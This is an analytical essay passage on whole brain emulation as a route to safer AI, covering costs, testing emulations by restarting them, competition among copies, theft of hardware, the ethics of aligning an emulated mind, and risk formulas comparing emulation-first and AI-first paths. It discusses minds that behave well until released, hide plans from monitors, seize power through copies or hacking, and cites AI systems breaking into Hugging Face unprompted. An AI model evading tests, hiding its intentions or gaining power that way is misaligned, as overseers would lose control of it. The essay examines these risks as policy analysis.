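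Distillation, which AI developers use to train a small network to imitate a large one, is the most plausible way to get an emulation that cheap. Developers would run the full emulation, record its inputs and outputs, and train a smaller network to give the same responses. If they could do this separately for each brain region, the signals passing between regions would give them an enormous amount of training data, and they would learn far more from each hour than they could from only what the emulated person said and did.

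The memo's guess is that developers could distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but it expresses much less confidence about months or years. To train a network on how someone's beliefs change over a year, developers might have to run the full emulation through that year. At five times human speed this would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million, and they would probably need more than one such year. They would also be putting a possibly conscious person through years of life to produce training data.

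A more basic problem is that a distilled network is only a simulation, so it might be excellent company and still invent memories, as the language model trained on a diary did. This may not matter much to an employer, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wanted the emulation as a copy of a particular person.

Cheaper hardware would also help. If the price of running an emulation halved every two years, it would fall from $40,000 an hour to $200 in about 15 years. But the same hardware would make AI, the main competitor to emulations, cheaper too, so emulations wouldn't necessarily become more competitive.

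### Who would pay for one

At the 2023 workshop, the independent researcher Jacob Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense only if its total cost, including scanning, is no higher than that of AGI. By the memo's estimates, emulation would cost far more. AGI might make emulated workers possible, but few employers would pay extra for a worker who had once been a person, so AGI is less likely to lead to emulation than the technical timetable suggests.

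Cannell mentioned a second motive, which is to go on living. Some people would pay a lot for that, especially if they were dying. At $40,000 an hour, living continuously as an emulation at human speed would cost about $350 million a year. A few billionaires could afford it, and one might pay for the first scan, but their demand is a much weaker reason to expect emulation than Hanson's copied lawyers. Governments and AI companies might also pay if they believed that emulated people would be safer to trust with power than the AI they had already built.

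## Whether emulated people would be safer than designed AI

Governments and AI companies might pay for emulations despite the cost if they expected an emulated person to be safer with power than a designed AI. An emulation would start with human motives, which nobody would have to define or train into it. This advantage holds only if the copy is accurate and its character doesn't change much afterwards.

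### The case for trusting an emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that emulations are "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. A designed AI could have any of a huge range of goals, and she thinks most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill us. An emulated person would already care about other people, at least as much as the original did.

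Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, divides the work of making a designed AI safe into two parts. Engineers would have to learn how to give an AI any goal they chose, and then how to specify values such as fairness in a way the AI could understand. A team that accurately copied a fair-minded person would not need to do either.

Eth also expects an emulation's abilities to be familiar, since the first one would be about as capable as a person. None of the seven billion people then alive had managed to take over the world, but the first designed AGI might be far more capable than any of them. The brain is also so messy that an emulation would probably improve itself slowly, giving people time to stop a dangerous one.

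Speed could give a careful team more time. Salamon imagines a country four years ahead of its nearest rival, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it used the lead to run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety. In general, a lead of $L$ years at speed $s$ gives them

$$s \times L \text{ years.}$$

At five times human speed, roughly the limit in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, emulations would experience four years as only 20. That would still be valuable, but only if they spent the time on safety instead of building more powerful AI, and if the rival had no emulations of its own.

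Eth suggests that emulations could also teach designed AI about human values, because they could give it more feedback in a day than biological people could. But on the memo's figures, each hour of an emulation's thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on how fast the emulation ran, so a company would do better to hire more biological people unless it was in a great hurry.

Eth draws a curve of expected safety against similarity to a human brain. As an AI becomes more brain-like, safety first falls, because the AI becomes messier and harder to align. Safety rises steeply only when the AI is so similar to a person that it shares human values. The curve illustrates an argument and doesn't plot data, but if it is roughly right, an almost accurate emulation could be much less safe than an accurate one.

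### Whether a slightly wrong copy is the same person

Eth thinks minor mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable because the brain can cope with small disturbances. This is probably true of wiring mistakes. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out.

Mistakes in the update rules could be worse, because a wrong rule affects every synapse it applies to, each time that synapse changes. If every update made a synapse 1 per cent stronger than it should, the errors would compound, and after 100 updates the synapse would be $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as strong as it should be. Real brains have mechanisms that keep synapses within a normal range, which would limit the damage, but the emulation would need to copy those accurately too.

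The memo compares an emulation with slightly wrong rules to someone who has taken a drug for a long time. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepine sedatives make it harder to form memories. The memo also claims that changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. This is its weakest example, since the effects of single genes on thinking have often turned out to be small or hard to replicate. On the memo's account, the emulation would be recognisably the same person but would learn and regulate her emotions differently and have a somewhat different personality.

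This comparison is fairly reassuring about identity. Hardly anyone thinks a friend becomes a different person, or can no longer be trusted, when she starts taking antidepressants. But doctors know what antidepressants usually do, and a patient can stop taking them. The effects of a mistake in an emulation might not resemble those of any known drug, and according to the memo, the mistake could put the model into states no biological brain can enter.

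An emulation's safety also depends on only some of the original person's traits. If the emulated engineer became worse at remembering names, she would be less like the original but no more dangerous. Losing her sense of guilt about hurting people could make her more dangerous, and her friends might take months to notice because she might still tell the same jokes and write the same code.

Slow changes like this would be hard to detect. Scanning destroys the brain, so there would be no living original to compare her with. If she ran at five times human speed, checking how she changed over a year of her experience would take ten weeks, and a company racing its competitors might not wait. If the first human emulation combines data from many people, as Schons expects, it won't be a copy of any one person, so its makers will have no past behaviour to judge it by.

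Using machine learning to fill in missing parts of an emulation would add another risk. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, each part filled in this way weakens the reason to think the emulation is safe.

### What power and modification would do to her

Even a perfect copy of a decent person would face a situation no decent person has faced before. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as "both very powerful" and "disconnected from humanity". It still argues that the upload would be "mostly-aligned" and that the danger from AGI makes the risk worth taking.

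The fact that none of seven billion people has taken over the world is weaker evidence for the safety of emulations than Eth suggests. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse his orders, and he eventually grows old and dies. An emulation could fill those jobs with copies of herself and would not have to age. Salamon warns that a single family of copies might gain control through economic power or by hacking.

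The cost of hardware would prevent this at first. The memo, using a forecast of chip production, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 for each emulation, that is enough for

$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000} = 2{,}000 \text{ emulations,}$$

and only if nobody used the chips for anything else. Two thousand copies of one engineer could do a lot of damage, but they couldn't replace an army and a civil service. The limit would weaken as chips became cheaper and more plentiful.

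Choosing carefully whom to copy might help. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone much better than themselves than someone much worse, though he acknowledges that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves. But the likely candidates are not especially likely to be cautious with power. Since scanning is fatal, living volunteers would probably be either dying or unusually willing to take risks. Hanson thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people preserved after death in the hope of later revival, if legal permission to experiment on their brains was easier to get.

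The danger grows if emulations change their own brains. Someone who doesn't understand how a brain produces intelligence could still try random changes on thousands of copies, keep the ones that score best on a test, and repeat. Because the test would measure only intelligence, kindness could gradually disappear. Most of the copies would probably be worse off, so the people most willing to run such a programme would be those least troubled by creating damaged versions of themselves.

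Eth answers that an emulation would not want to become someone she would disapprove of now. That reluctance would probably stop her from making any single drastic change, but it is less effective against many small ones, because the person who approves the tenth change has already been altered by the first nine. She could reduce the risk by waiting a long time between changes and letting unmodified people judge the results, but only if nobody else was about to overtake her.

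A corrupted emulation would probably still be less likely than a designed AI to kill everyone, because it would first have to lose much more of its concern for people. But people can be cruel, vengeful and fond of power. A corrupted emulation might therefore have reason to humiliate people, which an AI with no interest in them would not. Emulation could thus reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of tyranny.

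### Whether people are easier to inspect than AI

Eth thinks emulations would be much easier to screen than designed AI because psychologists and psychiatrists have a lot of experience with people and already know how to recognise antisocial tendencies. They would usually understand an emulation's explanation of her actions. But no psychologist has examined someone who could run at five times normal speed or command a thousand copies of herself. Hanson adds that people often detect lies from unconscious facial expressions, which an emulation might be able to control.

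Researchers could record every neuron in an emulation and still not know what the emulated person wants. They can already read every number in a language model, and they haven't been able to work out the model's goals from those numbers. Language models may be easier to monitor in one respect, because many of them write out some of their reasoning in words, while an emulated person could plan a betrayal without writing anything down.

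Salamon's other suggestion is to test an emulation, restart her from a saved state and test her again. Suppose she would abuse her power in one out of every 1,000 situations. If the testers put her through 3,000 different situations, with no memory of the earlier ones, the chance of catching her at least once would be

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

At an hour of her time per test, the series would cost between $24 million and $120 million by the memo's estimates. It would also reveal little if she could tell she was being tested.

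Developers could test an emulated person by copying and restarting her, a great advantage over biological people, who can't be restarted. But developers can test a designed AI the same way, and much more cheaply. Since restarting doesn't make an emulated person's motives any easier to check than an AI's, the case for emulation depends on her motives being better to begin with.

### What competition would reward

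Even if the first emulation passes every test, competition could leave her greatly outnumbered by copies of someone less careful. Suppose 99 cautious emulations each make one copy a year, while one ambitious emulation and all her copies each make a copy every month. If every copy can earn enough to cover its costs, after a year there will be 198 cautious emulations and 4,096 ambitious ones. The ambitious family will have grown from 1 per cent of the population to 95 per cent.

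In Hanson's 1994 essay, copying continues until wages fall to the lowest that some capable upload will accept. If hardware costs $h$ an hour and she insists on a further $m$ for herself, copying stays worthwhile while the wage $w$ satisfies

$$w > h + m.$$

At today's estimated hardware cost of $40,000 an hour, nobody would copy a lawyer to do work that pays $200 an hour. But if the hardware cost $1 an hour and the copy would work for another $5, lawyers' wages could fall to about $6 an hour, which few biological lawyers could live on.

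Investors would speed this up. An upload could borrow money to buy hardware for a copy, which could repay the loan from its wages. Hanson expects lenders to look for capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay. He also thinks uploads who see deletion as no worse than forgetting a party would do better than those who see it as death, because they would accept riskier work.

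Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. An upload who made copies just for the pleasure of having them would eventually run out of money. In the long run, selection would favour families that invested well, including in new skills and any leisure that made them more productive, and gave up pleasures that didn't pay for themselves. Salamon, citing Bostrom, mentions an even bleaker possibility, that engineers might learn to separate the skills a job needs from the rest of a human mind. Competition might then reward workers who kept few of the motives that made emulation seem safe.

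Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of this kind in detail. According to Eth's summary, most emulations in it would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. There is at least weak evidence that they would also be more law-abiding and trustworthy. Eth thinks such people would be better at avoiding an unsafe AI, but that fierce competition might lead companies to treat safety as a luxury. The effect of competition seems more worrying. An employer has good reason to choose workers who meet deadlines and don't steal, but much less reason to choose workers who would refuse to help with a profitable but dangerous project.

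All this assumes that designed AI can't do the work more cheaply. In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson reported that veteran AI researchers typically thought their field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total, which would leave plenty of time for an economy of emulations. AI has advanced far faster since. If running one emulation takes as many chips as running 200 AI workers, employers will have little reason to copy her, and the competition will mostly be between AI systems.

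### Hanson's more hopeful reading

Hanson's conclusion is much less gloomy than his description of wages suggests. Uploads would produce so much that total wealth would rise even as pay fell, and biological people could share in it by owning companies that lent to uploads. If fast uploads made the economy grow faster, interest rates might rise too. An accountant who lost a $60,000 salary would need $1.2 million in savings to replace it at 5 per cent interest, but only $240,000 at 25 per cent.

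Most people don't have $240,000 in savings either, so Hanson suggests new ways to invest, such as trading a share of one's future wages for shares in a fund. He would use any tax on uploads to compensate people who lost out, but he admits that governments often fail to arrange deals that would benefit everyone.

He also argues that low pay wouldn't necessarily be bad for the uploads. A woman who makes ten copies of herself knows they will be poorer than she is, much as parents know another child will cost them money, and she must think the copies' lives are worth having. This argument is fair for the first few copies, but it is weaker once lenders have spent years choosing the people most willing to accept such lives, because their agreement is then partly the lenders' doing.

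To prevent a revolt, Hanson recommends letting uploads live, work and trade among everyone else. His analogy is that short people could try to kill all tall people but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves have often rebelled, so he thinks treating uploads as property would be especially unwise.

### Theft, coercion and conflict

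Hanson's economic analysis is based on the assumption that uploads have to buy or rent their hardware. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider what happens if uploads can steal it. They conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal. A country or family of copies that could take over other people's computers could run more copies without paying for the hardware, and its rivals might feel they had to attack first.

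Thieves could also steal emulations. Hanson warns that pirates who obtained one copy of an emulation could make millions more and torture them to force them to work. This would be difficult with early emulations. A two-petabyte emulation would take more than 18 days to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, and the pirates would then need thousands of expensive chips to run it. Cheaper hardware would make the theft easier and much harder to trace.

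Computer security also affects whether emulation methods and software should be published openly. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would be safer if computers are secure, since no single group would then control the technology, but may be more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. They tentatively prefer openness. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against that preference, because AI systems got into a major company's computers without anyone asking them to. But one incident can't show whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the long run.

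Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson argued similarly in 1994 that the longer people put off uploading, the cheaper computers will be when it starts, so the first few uploads could multiply faster and take more of the jobs. More tentatively, Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it might be safer to scan many brains before fully understanding how they work, because the first emulations would then be more numerous and one person's copies would be less able to dominate.

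### Test versions that might suffer

The first emulations will probably be faulty. Hanson thought models with errors in details such as the hormonal control of emotions would be likely to go mad or attempt suicide. If such a model is conscious, its makers will have created someone in great distress just to find out what to fix.

The same problem arises earlier, with emulated animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards their moral status as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for how to treat them. For example, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, people should assume that pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is cruel too. Emulated mice might eventually replace living ones in laboratories, but Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports Sandberg's warning that making them accurate enough will probably require experiments on living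 animals first.

The case for protecting emulated people is stronger than the case for protecting designed AI, because emulated people could have memories, plans and fears like anyone else's. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. The obvious difference between an emulation and the original person is that the emulation runs on chips. This would matter if consciousness requires living cells, which some philosophers believe and nobody can currently rule out.

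Copying an emulated person would multiply whatever moral claims she has. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider mass-produced minds whose combined moral claims outweigh those of everyone already alive. If every copy deserves as much consideration as a biological person, whoever makes the most copies could gain the strongest claim to resources and votes.

It is also unclear what restarting an emulation does to her. Suppose the engineer spends a week in a test and her employer then restores a copy saved at the start. She might think she has lost a week's memories, or that the woman who lived through the week has died and been replaced by an earlier version. The employer could store the later version instead of deleting it, which would at least make it possible to run her again.

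### Safety measures and decent treatment

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that the measures people would use to make an emulation safe would mostly be wrong to use on a person. In its thought experiment, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is incoherent. Once she can think clearly, the company tricks her into believing she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain until she behaves as it wants.

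The company has a reason for each of these measures. The testers have to deceive Emma because she could behave well until her release if she knew she was in a test. They read her thoughts in secret because she might hide her plans if she knew. They confine her in case she is dangerous and change her beliefs if she decides that humans have no right to control her. Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs, including destroying unwanted versions, making her work without fair pay and denying her any political voice. They leave open whether an emulation could be made safe without mistreating her, but they think people should wait until they know how.

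OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she wouldn't exist without the tests. Bradley and Saad answer that giving a colleague a pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her later. A pleasant life for the final version also doesn't compensate the versions the company deleted along the way. The company might also say that a less ethical rival would otherwise succeed first. But if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear.

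The company might try to make Emma want to be treated this way. Other philosophers have imagined a conscious spacecraft whose makers give it an intense desire to dive into the sun. Bradley and Saad doubt that it would be right to build such a spacecraft. They also say Emma's case is different because nobody could install her values at the start, so the company would have to shape them through the same process she is supposed to approve of.

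Some of the numbers in the story are far beyond present technology. Emma experiences about ten million years in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, this would take about a million emulations running at once, 500 times as many as all the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2026 could support. The argument doesn't depend on such large numbers, since a single year of secret surveillance and false escapes would be a serious wrong.

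It doesn't need certainty about consciousness either. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable on current evidence to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. If she suffered for a tenth of her ten million years and the chance was only 1 per cent, the expected amount of suffering would still be

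$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000 \text{ years.}$$

They apply the same argument to advanced versions of today's AI. The argument is harder to dismiss for emulations because an accurate copy of a brain resembles something everyone agrees is conscious.

The argument is weaker for a faithful copy of one volunteer. Emma needs millions of years of training because she begins as an average of many people, while the engineer's copy would begin with the engineer's values, so the company wouldn't need to create new ones. The engineer could also agree to the tests before her scan, as people sometimes agree to experiments whose purpose they will learn only afterwards. But the copy would have to live with that agreement and might change her mind. If the company ignored her, the earlier consent would count for very little.

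A company could avoid most of these wrongs by treating her like any other employee, with pay, privacy and the right to leave. It would then have about as much control over her as it has over its other staff, and would have to rely mainly on her character. This might be acceptable for one engineer working at human speed, but it would be much riskier with thousands of fast copies in charge of a powerful AI, which is the job that people who want emulations for safety have in mind.

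## Comparing the total risk of emulation first and AI first

Building emulations before AI could be more dangerous than building AI first, even if an emulated person is safer than a designed AI. Somebody, perhaps the emulations themselves, would probably later build superintelligent AI, so humanity would have to survive the arrival of both.

In *Superintelligence*, as Eth summarises it, Bostrom argues that designed AI will eventually be the most powerful kind of AI, so people will face a dangerous transition to it whatever they build beforehand. Emulations would add a transition of their own. If superintelligent AI comes first and goes well, people may still build emulations later, but the superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of emulation, as Bostrom expects it would with nanotechnology.

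This assumes that designed AI would eventually surpass even much-improved emulations, which Eth thinks it probably would. Engineers could adjust an emulation until it was cleverer than any biological person, but it would still have the basic structure of a brain, while the designers of an AI can change anything.

### The risk of two transitions

Let $e$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes an existential catastrophe. Let $a_1$ be the chance that superintelligent AI causes one after emulations have arrived safely, and $a_0$ the chance that it causes one in a world without emulations. Emulation first is safer only if

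$$1-(1-e)(1-a_1) < a_0.$$

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a risk of 10 per cent, and that their help would then cut the risk from AI from 30 per cent to 15. The total risk with emulation first is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.85) = 23.5\%,$$

compared with 30 per cent for AI first. Nobody has measured any of these risks, but the formula shows how much emulations would have to help. Solving it for $a_1$ gives

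$$a_1 < \frac{a_0-e}{1-e} = \frac{0.30-0.10}{0.90} \approx 22\%.$$

Emulations would therefore have to reduce the AI risk from 30 per cent to below 22 per cent just to offset their own danger. If the initial AI risk were only 10 per cent, they could never offset it. This fits Bostrom's view, as *Superintelligence 27* reports it, that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans can learn to control AI.

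In answer to Bostrom, Eth expects $e$, the risk from the arrival of emulations, to be much smaller than the risk from the later shift to designed AI, so he thinks the effect of emulations on that shift matters most. If $e$ were only 2 per cent, emulations would need to cut the AI risk only from 30 per cent to about 28.5 per cent to keep the total risk from rising. Eth thinks $e$ is small mainly because emulations would start with human motives and roughly human abilities, but competition or modification could change both.

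The formula may also understate the risk of AI first, because it counts no risk from emulations that arrive afterwards. That is reasonable if the AI is a friendly superintelligence. But if AI stayed near human ability for decades, emulations could arrive before anything much more capable than people existed to keep them in check, and AI first would also involve two transitions.

### If the attempt produces brain-like AI

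So far the example assumes that people who try to build emulations succeed. They might produce brain-like AI instead, because AI companies could use what the project learned about the brain long before anyone could copy a whole person. Suppose this happens with probability $q$ and that brain-like AI carries a risk of 50 per cent. The total risk of the attempt is

$$(1-q) \times 0.235 + q \times 0.50.$$

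If $q$ is one half, the total risk of emulation first is about 37 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for AI first. The two orders are equally risky when $q$ is about 25 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the 50 per cent risk assigned to brain-like AI. If that risk were 40 per cent, the attempt would be worthwhile as long as $q$ was below about 39 per cent. If brain-like AI were no more dangerous than designed AI, the attempt couldn't raise the total risk above 30 per cent, whatever $q$ was. That could well be the case, since developers understand current designed AI so poorly.

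An attempt could also fail in a duller way, with designed AI simply arriving first. Let $s$ be the chance that the attempt puts emulations first, and suppose that if neither emulations nor brain-like AI wins, the risk stays at 30 per cent. Success lowers the risk by 6.5 percentage points and brain-like AI raises it by 20, so the attempt helps only if

$$0.065\,s > 0.20\,q.$$

To reduce total risk, a project has to be just over three times as likely to put emulations first as to produce brain-like AI. A project with a 2 per cent chance of the first and a 1 per cent chance of the second would slightly increase the risk.

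Eth accepts such a condition and supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first. He thinks this may be possible with nanoscale neural probes, which don't yet exist but would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because so much of the brain's processing happens at a scale that scans of dead tissue can't follow. Brain-like AI needs only general principles of how the brain works, which researchers might find without the probes, so the probes should help emulation more.

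Eth admits that the probes would also make brain-like AI more likely to come before designed AI, but he argues that this matters less. Emulation and brain-like AI need similar knowledge and will probably become possible at about the same time, so a few years' advantage could easily change which comes first. Designed AI needs different knowledge and could arrive long before or long after either, so a few years' advantage is less likely to change the order.

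The argument about close races is sound, but the choice of probes is questionable. A device that records synapses changing in a living brain would be excellent for discovering the update rules, which are probably the part of emulation research most useful to an AI company.

### Whether emulations would make AI safer

*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons Bostrom gives for expecting emulations to reduce the risk from AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would be less far ahead of everyone else. This smaller gap in ability would probably make the AI easier to control. Emulations might also be cleverer than biological people. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead enough to develop AI without worrying about rivals.

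They would also give AI safety researchers more time. The organiser of the forum dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* describes uploading as a third option, besides slowing AI down or making safety researchers more productive, because it would "simply" run the researchers faster. The dialogue compares this to Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated safety researcher, but suggests that a researcher who began as a human might be easier to trust.

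Eth argues that a team of highly capable emulations might not manage to build a safe AI, but that if they couldn't, biological people would be even less likely to. This is probably true if both teams have the same problem and the same number of years, but the emulations might have fewer. Suppose biological researchers would need 20 years to build superintelligence. If emulations did all the research five times faster, superintelligence would arrive in four years, and the safety researchers would have done only as much thinking as biological researchers would have done in 20.

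Faster thinking helps only if it speeds up safety research more than the research that makes AI powerful. There is some reason to think it would, because making AI more powerful requires chips, data centres and long training runs, which don't go faster when engineers think faster. Some safety research needs these too, but some of it is mostly thinking. A government or company could also assign most of its emulations to safety, which would be easier if it were well ahead of its rivals.

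Eth has other hopes that depend on emulations running much faster. One proposal for controlling AI is to connect it to people's nervous systems, so that a person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. Eth points out that it would be much easier to connect an AI to a virtual brain than to a living one, and that a virtual brain might be fast enough to keep up with the AI. He was relying on Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. An emulated person running at five times human speed would still be a serious bottleneck.

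He also suggests uploading people from many cultures. A well-coordinated group of them might approximate what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. An AI could then take its goals from the group. But after decades together inside computers, the group might agree on something most of humanity would reject. Their agreement would be reassuring only if biological people could still understand and accept their reasons.

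Emulations might also be tempted to build brain-like AI, since they could start from detailed working models of brains. Eth hopes they would be wise enough to wait for designed AI, and suggests that the wait would be shorter because they think so fast. But it might feel longer to them, since ten years would feel like 50 to an emulation running at five times human speed.

Coordination could affect the two risks in opposite directions. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman thinks such groups could increase the chance that human values are overridden, but could also help solve problems that require global cooperation. For example, they might be able to agree to delay superintelligent AI and keep the agreement. If the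 emulations that could keep such an agreement are also the ones most able to take power from everyone else, a low $a_1$ may come with a high $e$.

Bostrom is less confident than Eth. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks emulation would probably make the initial transition safer than going straight to AI, but he is unsure it would still be safer once the later transition to AI is included. He is partly worried about a world with many competing powers, which he thinks is more likely if emulations spread slowly. Eth's case is therefore strongest if a careful group gets emulations well before anyone can build superintelligence and uses the time mostly for safety.

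### Whether emulations would arrive gradually or suddenly

People would have more time to adapt if emulations arrived gradually, which would make $e$ smaller. Bostrom considers this a possible advantage of emulation over AI. The first emulations might be so inefficient that few computers could run them, and they would not be much cleverer than people, only faster and more numerous.

In *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace doubts that a transition to emulations would be slower. Most technologies improve gradually because engineers have to work out each step, but emulation would copy a design that evolution has already finished. A model with 90 per cent of what a lawyer's brain needs might be unable to do any legal work, while the completed model could do all of it. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson likewise calls emulation an all-or-nothing technology and expects it to displace most human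 workers quickly.

Much depends on which part of the technology arrives last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) applies this reasoning to AI, examining the claim that cheap computers as powerful as the brain will lead to human-level AI within about two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) explains what follows if the claim is right or wrong.

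If computing power is the last obstacle, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer large enough to run it. They will have little computing power left for copies, so the number of AIs can grow only as fast as the supply of computers. If the software is the last obstacle, computers will keep improving until someone writes it. There will then be a "hardware overhang", enough spare computing power to run many copies, or much faster ones, immediately. A late software breakthrough would therefore have more sudden effects than an early one.

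The same reasoning applies to emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) generated 100,000 scenarios to see when computing power, scanning and neuroscience might each be ready. This model gave the median date of 2064. It assumes that scanning takes about ten years once serious work begins and that the time needed for neuroscience is much less certain. The table shows how often each component arrived last, using two sets of data on the price of computing.

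| Last to arrive | Share of scenarios, main data | Share of scenarios, older data | Likely kind of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56 per cent | 32 per cent | Gradual, with working models of smaller animals as a warning |
| Scanning | 8 per cent | 17 per cent | Many emulations, perhaps copied from only a few people |
| Neuroscience | 35 per cent | 51 per cent | Possibly sudden, after years of little visible progress |

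Changing the price data changed the most common last component from computing power to neuroscience, so the shares are only a rough guide. The difference between the kinds of arrival is more informative. A million dollars bought at most one emulation when computing power came last, but often bought many when scanning or neuroscience came last, typically up to about 1,000 and in extreme scenarios billions. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take those extremes, which occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes very late.

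If someone solved scanning and neuroscience tomorrow, emulations would arrive gradually. On the figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only 20 of them. But if solving both problems takes another 20 years and the stock of chips doubles every two years, there will be 1,024 times as many chips, and 1 per cent of them could run about 20,000 emulations. Better chips and programs would increase the number further.

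Neuroscience currently looks more likely than computing power to be the last requirement for emulation to be met. Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, though slowly, while nobody knows the update rules even for small animals' brains. Unless this changes, emulation seems more likely to arrive suddenly than gradually. But there may be less spare hardware than this suggests, because AI companies will already be using the chips and anyone running emulations will have to outbid them.

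A gradual arrival isn't clearly better overall. It would make $e$ smaller, but it could leave $a_1$ almost unchanged, because a few emulations can't do much research. Twenty emulations at five times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 people. Running them would cost $800,000 an hour, enough to pay 4,000 biological researchers $200 an hour each. Thousands of cheap emulations might make AI much safer, but they would also find it much easier to take power.

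In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggests a way to reduce the danger of a late breakthrough. If AI software seems likely to be stuck for decades, people could work harder on scanning and neuroscience so that emulations arrive while computing power is still scarce. The research might reveal how thinking works and set off AI development instead, but he considers that a relatively good outcome in this case, since the AI would also arrive while computers limited its growth.

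This made more sense in 2010, when AI could plausibly have remained stuck, than it does after the progress of the past few years. The reasoning about copies also fits modern AI less well. A company now needs far more chips to train a model than to run it. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train and 16 to run, the company can run 6,250 copies on the same chips as soon as training ends. An emulation needs no such training run, so finishing one doesn't free up a comparable number of chips. This makes Bostrom's guess that emulations would arrive more gradually than AI more plausible than when he made it.

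### If AGI comes first

If the faster forecasts are right, AGI will arrive at least ten years before emulation, so emulation could realistically come before superintelligence but not before AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on emulation, as companies now do on AI, could make emulation arrive substantially sooner, but that anyone is unlikely to spend that much before AGI.

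People would face the risks of AGI whether emulations or superintelligence came next, so the condition for preferring emulations is the same as before. But in this case, somebody would also have to stop AI from improving while others built emulations. The memo predicts that without a worldwide moratorium, superintelligence would arrive before emulations could make any difference.

The memo imagines a moratorium with the same chance of collapsing every month. If that chance is one in twelve and building an emulation takes a year, the chance that the moratorium lasts long enough is

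$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{12} \approx 35\%.$$

Suppose the total risk is 23.5 per cent if the moratorium lasts and 30 per cent if it collapses. Waiting for emulations then reduces the risk only to about 27.7 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because the emulations would need more time to do any useful safety research, and the chance that the moratorium lasts two years is about 12 per cent.

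A moratorium would also give biological researchers time to make AI safer, with AGI to help them. If their work during the pause cut the AI risk from 30 per cent to 24, the total risk of emulation first would have to be below 24 per cent, and the 23.5 per cent in the example is barely lower. Since emulations would cost far more than AI systems or biological researchers, they would be worth waiting for only if they could do something the others couldn't, such as make decisions that people wouldn't trust any AI to make.

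A more ambitious plan would avoid the second transition by making an emulation superintelligent. Researchers would start with a faithful copy of a trustworthy person and improve her gradually until she could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. The memo objects that everyone else would have to stop improving designed AI in the meantime, even though it would already be more capable and easier to improve than an emulation. Making her far more intelligent might also change her character, in ways that could be harder to interpret than changes to a designed AI.

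The memo puts the chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a moratorium at about 1 per cent. In that case, it suggests, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed might reduce existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying the two gives an expected reduction of 0.1 percentage points, before allowing for the chance that the emulations arrive too late. These are guesses, and someone who expects governments to impose a long moratorium could reasonably choose a much higher number. But a longer moratorium would also give people more time to make designed AI safe without emulations.

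## Biological cognitive enhancement and the pace of the other routes

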